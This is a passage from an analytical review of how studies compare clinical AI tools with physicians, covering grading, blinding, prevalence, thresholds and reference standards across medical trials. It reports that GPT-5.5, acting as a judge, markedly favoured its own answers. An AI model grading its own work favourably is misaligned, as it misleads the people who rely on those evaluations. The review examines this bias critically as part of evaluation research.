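MYCIN had the highest total, but the best Stanford specialist was only two ratings behind. The evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beat them. Ten cases is also a very small sample. The statistical test found a difference somewhere among the ten prescribers, and the student's low score must have contributed a good deal to it.

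Specialists scored no higher than MYCIN's 65%, because the evaluators disagreed among themselves about the right treatment. In one case, four evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and four others rejected it because they wanted a second drug. Without the physicians' scores, a reader might conclude that MYCIN gave unacceptable advice a third of the time. The study also checked, without relying on opinion, whether the drugs would have worked against the germ that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN's choices would have worked in all ten cases, while the student's would have failed in three.

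This design is still stricter than the emergency study's in two respects. It used outside evaluators who had no part in the project, and they did not know that a computer was involved, so they had no reason to search the prescriptions for signs of one. Keeping evaluators unaware in this way would be hard today, because any physician who receives a stack of anonymous answers is likely to suspect that some came from AI. Unlike the emergency study, the study by Yu and colleagues did not test whether the blinding worked.

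### Specialist graders and model judges

MYCIN's evaluators had all published reports on treating meningitis. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, also matched graders to questions by expertise, across 30 specialties, so cardiologists, for example, judged questions about the heart. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and had 149 practising physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No physician wrote any of the answers, so the study compares only AI systems, but a comparison with physicians could use the same grading.

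The physicians preferred OpenEvidence. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21.1 points. But even matched specialists often disagreed. Two graders of the same pair were within one step of each other on a five-point preference scale about three quarters of the time. Agreement beyond chance (κ) was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities, and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. These κ values are lower than in the emergency study, probably because choosing the better of two good answers is more subjective than checking whether a list contains a known diagnosis.

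Feng and colleagues chose direct comparison over a fixed marking scheme, but longer answers still had an advantage. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. It trailed on accuracy by 23.2 points in those comparisons but was about level with its rivals when its answer was longer. Claude and Gemini also lost ground on accuracy when their answers were shorter. Longer answers may contain more correct information, so they may deserve part of this advantage. A study that compares physicians' brief notes with a model's full page has the same problem, which a single word limit for everyone would reduce.

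The study also shows how familiarity can weaken blinding. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among graders who had an account with it and 22.6 among those who did not. Regular users may have recognised its style or come to like that kind of answer. The main analysis left out citations because they could reveal which system had written an answer. The company that makes OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the graders, although independent researchers did the analysis without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only about 1% completed the evaluation, so the graders may not be typical.

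The researchers then had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Tau averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which markedly favoured its own answers. Pooling the three models' judgments gave −0.07, so adding judges did not help. With only four systems to rank, one swap between neighbours changes tau by 0.33. The physicians also rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so some of the disagreement may concern differences too small to matter.

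The model judge did much better in Microsoft's study, where physicians disagreed with o3's grades on only five of 112 answers. Its task was easier because it compared each answer with a published diagnosis and did not have to decide what makes an answer good. A model can probably grade free-text diagnoses against a reference standard if specialists check a blinded sample of answers from both physicians and models. Specialists should grade treatment plans and the quality of reasoning themselves, because these have no single correct answer.

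## Virtual urgent care and other studies in which physicians could see the AI's answer

In the emergency study, physicians never saw the models' diagnoses, and the graders did not know whose list they were marking. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care clinic that the Cedars-Sinai health system runs with the company K Health. Its reviewers, who were not blinded to the source of the recommendations, rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. The physicians could also have read the AI's advice before they decided, and the researchers do not know how often they did.

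### The AI's first advice and the physician's final decision

A patient answers about 25 questions from K Health's AI in the clinic's app. The AI combines the answers with the medical record, ranks possible diagnoses and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. The physician then talks to the patient by video and makes the final decision. Physicians had to scroll down in the record to see the AI's suggestions. In ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*, Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author of the study, says its "major uncertainty" is whether they did.

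The visits took place in June and July 2024. The researchers included only respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye and dental symptoms, because earlier work had shown that the AI was accurate on them. Of the 639 visits with complete records, they excluded 133 in which the AI gave no advice because it could not determine with confidence whether the patient needed an emergency department. The comparison therefore covers common complaints for which the AI's confidence was high enough to give advice. Physicians had to make a decision in every visit, including the 133 that were excluded.

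In 262 of the 461 visits, the physician's diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all matched the AI's. Four physicians reviewed all 199 visits with a mismatch and a random 85 of the others, which the researchers weighted to represent all 262. Two of the four scored each visit. If their scores differed by more than one level, a third joined them to discuss the case.

| Rating | AI's advice | Physicians' decisions |
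|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, with equal scores in the rest. Urinary complaints made up a fifth of the visits but accounted for about two thirds of the AI's net advantage. When reviewers preferred the AI, it was most often because the physician had left out a test or treated the patient without one, such as a urine culture for someone with repeated infections. Much of the AI's lead therefore seems to come from following testing guidelines more closely, which is useful but is not the same as diagnosing better.

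The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, because its advice had a fixed structure and the physicians' notes did not. Rewriting both in one format, as the emergency team did, would have hidden the most obvious difference. K Health also paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviewing. Knowing the source matters most when the right score is debatable, as it often was here, since 114 of the 199 mismatched visits needed a third reviewer. Reviewers discussed the cases they disagreed on most before recording their final scores, and the published κ of 0.756, which suggests good agreement, describes only those final scores.

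The AI and the physicians also had different information. The AI had only the patient's answers and the medical record, while the physicians also saw the patient by video. The reviewers also read a transcript of the visit, so they could mark the AI down for missing something that the patient first mentioned to the physician. But they could not watch the video, so a physician who made a diagnosis by looking at a red eye may have received too little credit.

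### Which way exposure pushes the result

If physicians copy the AI, the two sets of decisions become more alike and the gap between them narrows. Deliberate departures from the AI's advice can push the gap either way. Suppose that the AI's plan is optimal in 77 of 100 visits and that a physician working alone would choose an optimal plan in 65:

| What the physician does with the AI's plan | Physician's optimal plans | AI's lead |
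|---|---|---|
| Never looks at it | 65 | 12 |
| Copies it every time | 77 | 0 |
| Copies it, but corrects 8 of its 23 poor plans | 85 | −8 |
| Distrusts it, and rejects 5 good plans that they would have chosen alone | 60 | 17 |

Only the first row compares the AI with an independent physician. A real clinic will have some physicians of each kind, so the AI's published 10-point lead could be larger or smaller than its lead over physicians without access to the AI.

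Zeltzer and colleagues consider their result a conservative estimate of how much AI could improve care. This is reasonable with respect to copying, because physicians who copy the AI cannot give it a lead. Seeing the AI's suggestions also mostly helped physicians in the kidney trial described earlier, where Bentegeac and colleagues found that incorrect suggestions led physicians to abandon only 1 of 69 correct answers. If the urgent care physicians used the advice in the same way, they would have done worse without it. But the result is not conservative in other respects, because the unblinded reviewing and the choice of visits could both have favoured the AI.

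Physicians who never scrolled down were not fully independent of the AI either. They began with a summary of the symptoms the AI had collected from the patient. Before the video visit, the app also showed patients information about conditions that matched their symptoms. A patient who has just read about sinus infections may tell the physician that she has one. The 57% agreement between the AI and the physicians therefore does not show how often they would agree if they worked independently.

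### Physicians' answers in HealthBench

For HealthBench, its test of how well models respond in conversations about health, OpenAI had some physicians write answers without AI and others improve answers that models had written. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI had first worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations. The physicians also wrote 48,562 marking criteria, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

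Unaided physicians had the lowest scores. Physicians who started from the answers of September 2024 models improved those answers. By April 2025, the unedited answers of GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' answers. The Decoder reports overall scores of 0.60 for o3 and 0.32 for GPT-4o, a model from August 2024.

Only the unaided physicians can serve as a human baseline. A physician who receives a model's answer and changes nothing gets the model's score, so an editing group's score rises whenever OpenAI supplies a better model. Treating that score as a human baseline would make physicians appear to improve between 2024 and 2025 even if their own ability hadn't changed. It is more useful to compare an editing group's answers with the model answers it started from, which shows whether physicians still add anything.

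Even the unaided group is a weak baseline for medical skill. OpenAI acknowledges that physicians do not normally write chat-style answers, and the test scored completeness as one of five qualities, so a brief, correct reply could lose points. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades agreed with one another. This supports the grades overall, but a model can agree with physicians on most answers and still favour its own.

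### GPT-4 alone in a trial of physicians with GPT-4

In a randomised trial, researchers can control exposure by deciding who gets the AI. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, with or without GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Blinded graders scored the whole answer, so a score of 75% does not mean that 75% of a physician's diagnoses were correct.

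Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its adjusted lead over physicians working without it was 16 points (confidence interval 2 to 30).

The result for GPT-4 alone came from a secondary analysis, not a randomised arm. The researchers wrote and refined a prompt, then ran it three times on each case. They mixed these answers with the physicians' before grading, so the grading was equally fair to both. But random assignment made only the two groups of physicians comparable. GPT-4 alone differed from physicians who had GPT-4 in at least three ways: who wrote the prompt, how much of the case the model received, and whether a physician then changed the answer.

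The gap between 92% and 76% therefore does not show how much physicians lost by ignoring good advice, because many of them may never have received advice as good as the answers the researchers obtained. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompts and a reluctance to abandon a first impression.

*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used chat logs from two randomised trials to sort physicians into four groups. Some pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote a summary and some typed short queries as they would into a search engine. No group scored higher than the others, so giving the model too little of the case is probably not the main explanation. But physicians chose their own approach, and those who wrote short queries may have been better diagnosticians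 to begin with.

The kidney trial fixed GPT-5's suggestions in advance, so physicians' prompts could not affect them. The performance gap between assisted physicians and GPT-5 alone is therefore much better evidence that physicians failed to adopt correct suggestions.

### Larger gains in later trials

Most later trials found that physicians did better with a language model:

- *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 physicians to five cases about treatment, and is the source of the 6.5-point gain discussed in the previous section. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.
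- *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* randomised 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands to work with or without GPT-4o, and found a significant improvement on written cases.
- A 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, trained physicians in a lower-middle-income country to use AI. They scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without.

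The differences in the gains do not show that newer models help more. Physicians in the kidney trial's control group had no other resources to consult in place of the AI, while those in the 2023 trial could look things up. The training in the Qazi trial could also have affected the gains.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the six cases from the 2023 trial, which makes the two studies easier to compare. The researchers built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own answer and then described where it matched the physician's and where it differed. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's answer first and 43 answered before seeing it.

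| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' answers before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not significant, and neither was the AI's lead. (The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone.)

The AI's answers were not independent of the physicians' answers. In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their answers into the chat together with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case by itself before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. The model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases from this group, compared with 3% of 29 matching cases from the other group, where the model had not seen a physician's answer.

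This is cross-contamination in the opposite direction, from the physician to the model. It would make the model's second opinion look like independent confirmation when the model was partly repeating the physician's answer. Telling the model to ignore that answer is not enough, so researchers need to run the model on the case alone and save its answer before showing it the physician's. Everett and colleagues calculated the AI-alone score from the group in which the AI answered first, so this problem did not affect that score.

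### Recording the answer before the AI appears

The most direct safeguard is to save each physician's answer before any AI output appears. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this with community health workers, who have less training than physicians, at two clinics in Nigeria. The health worker examined a real patient and saved a plan. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient, made an independent plan and rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

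The researchers also kept the AI's answer from reaching the physician through the patient, which was possible at Cedars-Sinai. They trained the health workers not to tell patients anything about a diagnosis, and asked patients to repeat their whole history to the physician. They ran extra laboratory tests only after the patient had gone home, so the results could not influence which tests the physician ordered.

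The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. For almost a month at the start, the software always showed the unassisted plan first, so a physician who noticed the pattern could have told which plan was which. The researchers therefore used only the 491 of 660 visits that came after they fixed this for the physicians' ratings.

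People may put in less effort on their first answer when they know that AI help is coming, so a saved first answer may not show what they would do without AI. This may explain the low first scores in the kidney trial. There is no sign of it in the study by Everett and colleagues, where first answers averaged 75%, close to the 74% median of the 2023 control group on the same cases. But the graders and physicians were different, so this is weak reassurance. Adding a control group that never expects AI help would check for this effect, but it requires recruiting more physicians.

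### Logs, supervision and questions afterwards

Researchers can use logs to check whether physicians opened the AI's output. Goh and colleagues saved the chats from their study accounts, and all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4. The clinic at Cedars-Sinai could have recorded which physicians scrolled down to the AI's suggestions. But physicians may open a page without reading it. They may also seek advice mainly on difficult cases, so if they did worse after looking at the AI's suggestions, the difficulty of those cases could be the reason. Hiding the suggestions in a random half of visits would avoid this problem and let researchers measure how much the suggestions help.

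Logs of the study's own software cannot detect a participant using a chatbot on a phone. Supervision makes such use harder, although less so online. Coordinators watched the sessions in the 2023 trial, but 39 of the 50 physicians took part remotely, where a coordinator can easily miss a phone beside the keyboard. Supervised participants may also fail to follow instructions. Everett and colleagues had a facilitator in every session, with at most five participants, yet 6 of the 43 physicians in the group that answered first departed from the procedure in at least one case. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. These departures, which the software logged, look like slips rather than cheating.

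Researchers can also ask participants afterwards which tools they used. This is easy to do and catches people who misunderstood the rules or read an AI summary at the top of a search page. It will miss many who knowingly broke the rules, particularly if they think they could lose their payment by admitting it. Asking a neutral question about all resources, and promising that the answer won't affect payment, should work better than asking whether someone cheated. The main analysis should still include participants who admit using AI, because removing them from one group could make the groups less comparable, but a second analysis can leave them out.

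There are few figures on how often physicians use language models against instructions. Goh and colleagues told their control group not to use them but did not report how often participants broke this rule. Physicians are probably more tempted to do so now, because more of them use language models regularly. In the 2023 trial, 16% of participants used them at least weekly. A year later, 39% did in the study by Everett and colleagues, although physicians who volunteer for AI studies may use AI more than their colleagues do.

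The effect of secret use is easier to estimate than its frequency. If it helps control physicians as much as permitted use helps the AI group, then:

measured benefit = true benefit × (1 − share of control physicians who use AI)

If the true benefit of AI were 10 points and one in five control physicians secretly used it, the trial would measure a benefit of 8 points. In the 2023 trial, 80% of the control group would have had to use AI secretly, in supervised sessions, to reduce a true benefit of 10 points to the 2 points measured. Secret use is therefore an unlikely explanation for that result, but it could matter much more in an unsupervised online study whose participants use chatbots every day.

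### When colleagues share a clinic

In routine care, physicians without the AI can learn from colleagues who have it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI that commented on their notes, and officers from both groups worked in the same clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

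Individual log-ins kept the control group from accessing the AI, except when a temporary software error led to 45 recorded violations among more than 9,000 visits. Officers could still discuss patients or pass on what they had learned, which Agweyu and colleagues note would make the groups more alike and hide some of the AI's effect.

Randomising whole clinics would have prevented most of this, but it costs a great deal of precision. Patients of the same officer or clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The design effect measures this loss:

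design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients in each randomised unit and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. The researchers planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.0056. The 16 clinics averaged 584 patients each. With the same *ρ*, randomising clinics instead of officers would raise the design effect to about 4.3, and the trial's 9,347 patients would provide as much information as about 2,200 patients with uncorrelated outcomes, down from about 6,200. The true loss would probably be smaller, because patients who see different officers in the same clinic should be less alike than patients who see the same officer.

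Randomising officers was probably better than randomising clinics because there were so few clinics, and particularly because the officers saw patients in separate rooms. Randomising clinics makes more sense when colleagues share a computer or discuss most patients together, and when there are enough clinics to keep the groups similar.

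## Prostate scans and skin lesions: test readings against routine care

The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial were treating their own patients. In most comparison studies, physicians are taking a test, and they may do better or worse on it than they do at work. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) found that one AI system outperformed radiologists who read scans for the study but only matched the reports that hospitals had written in routine care.

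### Two comparisons in one study

Men with raised PSA, a blood protein that can signal prostate cancer, often have an MRI scan before a biopsy. Radiologists score suspicious areas from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and a score of 3 or more normally leads to a biopsy. PI-CAI tested how well radiologists and the AI found clinically significant cancer, meaning Gleason grade group 2 or higher under the microscope. The researchers developed the AI on 9,207 scans and tested it on 1,000 others from the Netherlands and Norway. The reference standard was pathology and at least three years of follow-up.

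For the reader test, 62 radiologists from 20 countries read 400 of the test scans. The researchers divided the readers and scans into four blocks, so each radiologist read about 100 scans (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*).

| | Reader test | Routine care |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 400 | 1,000 |
| Radiologists' information | MRI with contrast dye, age, PSA, prostate volume | MRI, patient's history, advice from colleagues |
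| AI's information | MRI without contrast dye, age, PSA, prostate volume | The same |
| Sensitivity at which the two were compared | 89.4% | 96.1% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| AI's specificity | About 79% | 68.9% |

In each comparison, the researchers set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity at a PI-RADS score of 3 or more. In the reader test, the AI produced 50.4% fewer false positives at that threshold, giving it a specificity of 79%. When the researchers matched specificity instead, the AI found 6.8% more cancers. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91 for the AI and 0.86 for the radiologists.

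The comparison with routine care was a non-inferiority test, which is used to determine whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 5 points. The abstract reports that the researchers did not confirm non-inferiority, but also that the AI's specificity was at worst 4 points lower, which is within the margin and would normally count as success. In UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025), the first author, Anindo Saha, says the study missed non-inferiority by about one false positive. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* reports a failure to show non-inferiority, while the researchers call the AI comparable to routine care. At equal sensitivity, the two specificities were almost identical, give or take about 4 points, and this estimate is clearer than either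 label.

### Why the two results differ

The AI's specificity was 10 points lower in the second comparison because the researchers had to set it to flag more patients to match the higher sensitivity of the routine reports. The drop therefore does not mean that the AI read the scans less well. The radiologists had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity in routine care. Greater caution alone would not explain this, because it would have raised their sensitivity but lowered their specificity.

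The case mix explains some of the difference. At a sensitivity of about 96%, the AI's specificity was 57.7% on the 400 scans and 68.9% on all 1,000. The smaller set may have contained a few cancers that were harder to detect.

It does not explain all of it. Twilt and colleagues also report the hospitals' original scores for the 400 scans. The hospitals scored 206 patients at 3 or more, while the average test reader flagged about 232, of whom about 113 had no significant cancer. The hospitals could have raised that many false alarms only if they had missed 40 of the 133 cancers, so their radiologists were almost certainly more specific than the average test reader on the same scans.

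Saha attributes the difference to the patient's history and advice from colleagues, which the test readers lacked. That is a reasonable explanation, but several other things changed at the same time:

- The screen was unfamiliar. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) notes that radiologists read the scans in a controlled online viewer and not at their own workstations. They had training beforehand, which should have reduced the problem.
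- The list of information given to readers includes no earlier scans. A dark patch that has looked the same for five years is much less worrying than one that appeared this spring, and a single scan cannot show which it is.
- Nothing happened to the patient as a result. A false alarm in a test sends nobody for a biopsy, and a missed cancer harms nobody, so a tired reader has less reason to look at an unclear scan again.
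- The radiologists were different people. Most of the scans came from busy hospitals whose own radiologists may simply have been better than the average test reader.

PI-CAI cannot separate these causes. Experience made only a modest difference within the test group. The area under the curve was 0.869 for the 46 expert readers and 0.833 for the others, both below the AI's 0.91. The researchers could have measured how much the history contributed by giving it to half of the test readers.

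Even in the routine comparison, the AI did not have the patient's history or the contrast images. Matching a hospital's report with less information is a considerable achievement, and arguably more useful than beating readers in a test. According to UroToday, three newer models had outperformed the system by December 2025.

### A skin algorithm that beat one group of physicians and lost to another

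Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks*, found a larger change in ranking. They studied 10,426 skin growths that a Seoul hospital had biopsied over 11 years, 1,222 of them malignant. Each biopsy request listed the diagnoses the examining physician was considering, so the researchers could score 65 physicians who had examined the patients. They also had 44 other dermatologists read 30 of the cases each, 1,320 in all, from photographs without clinical information. The algorithm had only photographs in both comparisons.

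| Comparison | Who diagnosed | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care, 10,426 cases | Examining physicians | 70.2% | 95.6% |
| | Algorithm | 62.7% | 90.0% |
| Photograph test, 1,320 cases | Dermatologists | 65.8% | 85.7% |
| | Algorithm | 66.9% | 87.4% |

The algorithm performed about as well as dermatologists who saw only photographs and clearly worse than physicians who had examined the patients. These results use each physician's first diagnosis and the algorithm's stricter threshold. The examining physicians also outperformed the algorithm when the researchers counted their first three diagnoses and used the algorithm's more lenient threshold.

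The ranking is clearest for the exact diagnosis, because all three results come from the same 1,320 cases. The first diagnosis was correct in 68.1% of cases for the examining physicians, 49.5% for the algorithm and 37.7% for the dermatologists with photographs. The algorithm would therefore have appeared about 12 points more accurate than physicians in a study with only the photograph test, but about 19 points less accurate in one with only the routine diagnoses.

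Han and colleagues conclude that clinical information accounted for the difference, and acknowledge that naming a disease from photographs alone was an unusual task for dermatologists. But the 30-point gap between the two groups of physicians cannot be attributed to the patient's history alone, because the examining physicians could also feel the lesion and look at the rest of the skin, and they were different people from those who read the photographs.

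The list of possible answers also affected the results. Dermatologists in the photograph test chose from 32 diagnoses, while the algorithm could return any of 178. When the researchers restricted the algorithm to the same 32, its top-3 accuracy rose above even that of the examining physicians. That comparison is unfair to the physicians, because no one narrows the options for them in a clinic. But the same restriction would have made the photograph test fairer, and it would have increased the algorithm's lead there.

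The biopsy request is also an imperfect record of what the physicians decided. They had sent all of these lesions for biopsy, including the 30% of cancers that they first diagnosed as benign. If the decision to biopsy counts as a positive result, their sensitivity was 100%, because the study could not include cancers that nobody biopsied. A physician who has already ordered a biopsy can write down the most likely diagnosis without worrying that a mistake will leave a cancer untreated.

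### The same accuracy at 50% and 2% prevalence

Researchers often enrich a test set, adding patients with the disease so that they can measure sensitivity without collecting thousands of scans. This changes what a positive result means, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

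Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and a physician has 70% and 95%. Each assesses 1,000 patients, first in an enriched test set and then in a screening clinic.

| Prevalence | Who diagnosed | Cancers found | False alarms | Positive predictive value | All patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Model | 450 of 500 | 100 | 82% | 85.0% |
| 50% | Physician | 350 of 500 | 25 | 93% | 82.5% |
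| 2% | Model | 18 of 20 | 196 | 8% | 80.2% |
| 2% | Physician | 14 of 20 | 49 | 22% | 94.5% |

More than four in five of the model's alarms are real in the test set, but only about one in 12 are real in the clinic. The ranking by overall accuracy also reverses, although neither the model nor the physician has changed. In the test set, the model finds 100 more cancers than the physician with only 75 more false alarms, while in the clinic it finds four more cancers with 147 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile in the clinic depends on how much a biopsy harms the patient and how much a missed cancer does.

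The negative predictive value, the share of patients with a negative result who are healthy, moves the other way, rising from 89% to 99.7% for the model. That is only slightly above the 98% of the clinic's patients who are healthy to begin with.

*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, a 2026 study of a referral hospital, shows how high prevalence can inflate positive predictive value. It compared routine readings with licensed AI software in 959 patients, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer. The positive predictive value was 88.7% for the radiologists and 90.3% for the AI, but it would have been 86.5% if every patient had been called positive. The radiologists' specificity was only 20.9%, and the AI's was 37.2%.

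Sensitivity and specificity may also change, because a clinic's cancers may be smaller and earlier than those in a test set. pharmaphorum's *Autonomous AI can spot cognitive decline in medical notes* reports that one system's sensitivity fell from 91% in balanced testing to 62% in real-world conditions. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports a much smaller change, with an area under the curve of 0.93 on scans from other centres and 0.92 on 1,978 consecutive routine scans. A good result on an enriched set may well be repeated in consecutive patients, but studies need to check this.

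PI-CAI's reader test used a random sample of 400 scans rather than an enriched one, so its prevalence of 33% reflects the patients the participating hospitals scan. Prevalence was much lower, at 4%, in one of the screening trials that the same group has since turned to.

### Thresholds chosen after seeing the answers

A developer who already knows which patients have cancer can pick the threshold that works best on that test set. Suppose the set contains 20 melanomas and the developer lowers the threshold until the model catches 19, for a sensitivity of 95%. The threshold is then just below the nineteenth-highest melanoma score. A new melanoma from the same population has a 19 in 21 chance of scoring above that point, so the expected sensitivity is about 90%, and the other 5 points came from fitting the threshold to these 20 patients.

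This effect shrinks as the number of cancers grows. PI-CAI also set the AI's threshold on the test data to match the radiologists, but its reader test included 133 cancers, so the same calculation gives a loss of less than 1 point. The larger problem is practical, because a hospital cannot match the AI to its radiologists' sensitivity on next week's patients when it does not yet know who has cancer. Han and colleagues avoided both problems by using two thresholds they had fixed in an earlier study.

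The choice of which figure to match can matter more than how the threshold is fitted. In PI-CAI, the same AI either halved the false alarms or found 6.8% more cancers, depending on which figure was matched, so a press office can report whichever result sounds better. Researchers should specify the threshold, or the rule for finding it, before anyone runs the model on the test cases.

### Reference standards that favour one side

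The reference standard can favour physicians if they helped to set it. Suppose three radiologists decide by majority vote whether each scan shows cancer, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. One of them is also a reader in the study and gives the same answers in both roles. She will agree with the panel on 84% of scans, because her own vote helps to form the majority. An equally skilled outside radiologist or model will agree on about 74%.

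Biopsy is less objective than it looks, because physicians decide who has one. In routine care, patients with a reassuring scan usually go home without a biopsy, and researchers have two unsatisfactory ways to handle them. They can leave those patients out, as happened in the high-prevalence study, where everyone had a biopsy. This could exclude many patients whom the radiologists had correctly cleared, which would lower the radiologists' specificity. Or they can count those patients as healthy, as *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a 2025 study of 252 patients at UK hospitals, did. The area under the curve was 0.95 for radiologists working with a multidisciplinary team and 0.91 for the AI. However, the radiologists could not be marked wrong on patients who went home without a biopsy, while any alarm from the AI on those patients counted as false.

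PI-CAI reduced this problem by following patients for at least three years. In the reader test, 72 of the 400 patients had no tissue sample, so their diagnoses depended on follow-up alone. Twilt and colleagues still list the bias as a limitation.

Unconfirmed negative scans became a serious enough problem in the follow-up work to change the main comparison. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to test a faster successor to the PI-CAI system on 2,010 patients from three trials. In the largest group, from a Swedish screening trial, 765 of 1,143 patients had no biopsy or follow-up to confirm a negative scan. The researchers assume that about 3% of such patients have a significant cancer, which would be about 23 people. Since the known cancers number about 194, the radiologists'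 apparent sensitivity of nearly 100% could really be about 89%. If an AI found half of the hidden cancers, those 11 or 12 correct detections would be counted as false alarms.

The plan therefore does not use the historical readings as its main comparator. It asks whether the AI agrees with the standard diagnosis about as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, allowing a margin of 5 points. The radiologists' rate comes from the PI-CAI reader test, adjusted for prevalence:

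| Patients | Prevalence | Radiologists' estimated agreement | AI must exceed | Agreement if every scan is called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic trial, 11 countries | 30% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Screening trial, Sweden | 17% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 83% |
| Screening trial, UK | 4% | 73.0% | 68.0% | 96% |

This approach keeps every patient in the analysis, but its standard is too easy to meet. The last column, which is not in the plan, shows that a system would pass in all three groups without finding a single cancer, even after allowing for chance. The plan's rule for choosing a threshold would not produce such a system, and the researchers will report sensitivity and specificity separately. Those figures should count for more than the result on agreement. The standard is also based on radiologists working under test conditions, without the patient's history, so meeting it would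 not show that the AI matches radiologists in routine care.

The researchers also plan to estimate the hidden cancers statistically. For each patient without a biopsy, a model will draw a disease status 100 times, based on age and PSA. The repeated draws represent the uncertainty fairly, but this method cannot credit an AI for detecting a hidden cancer on the scan, because the model does not use the scan.

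A model gains an advantage when the label comes from the same information that the model received. In this plan, the standard diagnosis for patients without a biopsy comes from two expert radiologists who read the MRI scan. If they and the AI all miss a faint tumour, the test marks the AI correct. A model trained on radiologists' opinions will tend to share their mistakes, so the test will overstate its accuracy. Labels based on biopsies or later illness do not have this weakness.

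Checking only the disagreements can make an AI look more accurate than it is. In the cognitive-decline study, people reviewed the AI's conclusions, and an independent expert re-evaluated the cases on which they disagreed. The expert could reclassify an apparent AI error as correct, but never saw the cases in which the AI and the reviewer made the same mistake. Sending the expert a random sample of the agreements too would provide an estimate of how many shared mistakes there were.

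### The dispute over care by AI alone

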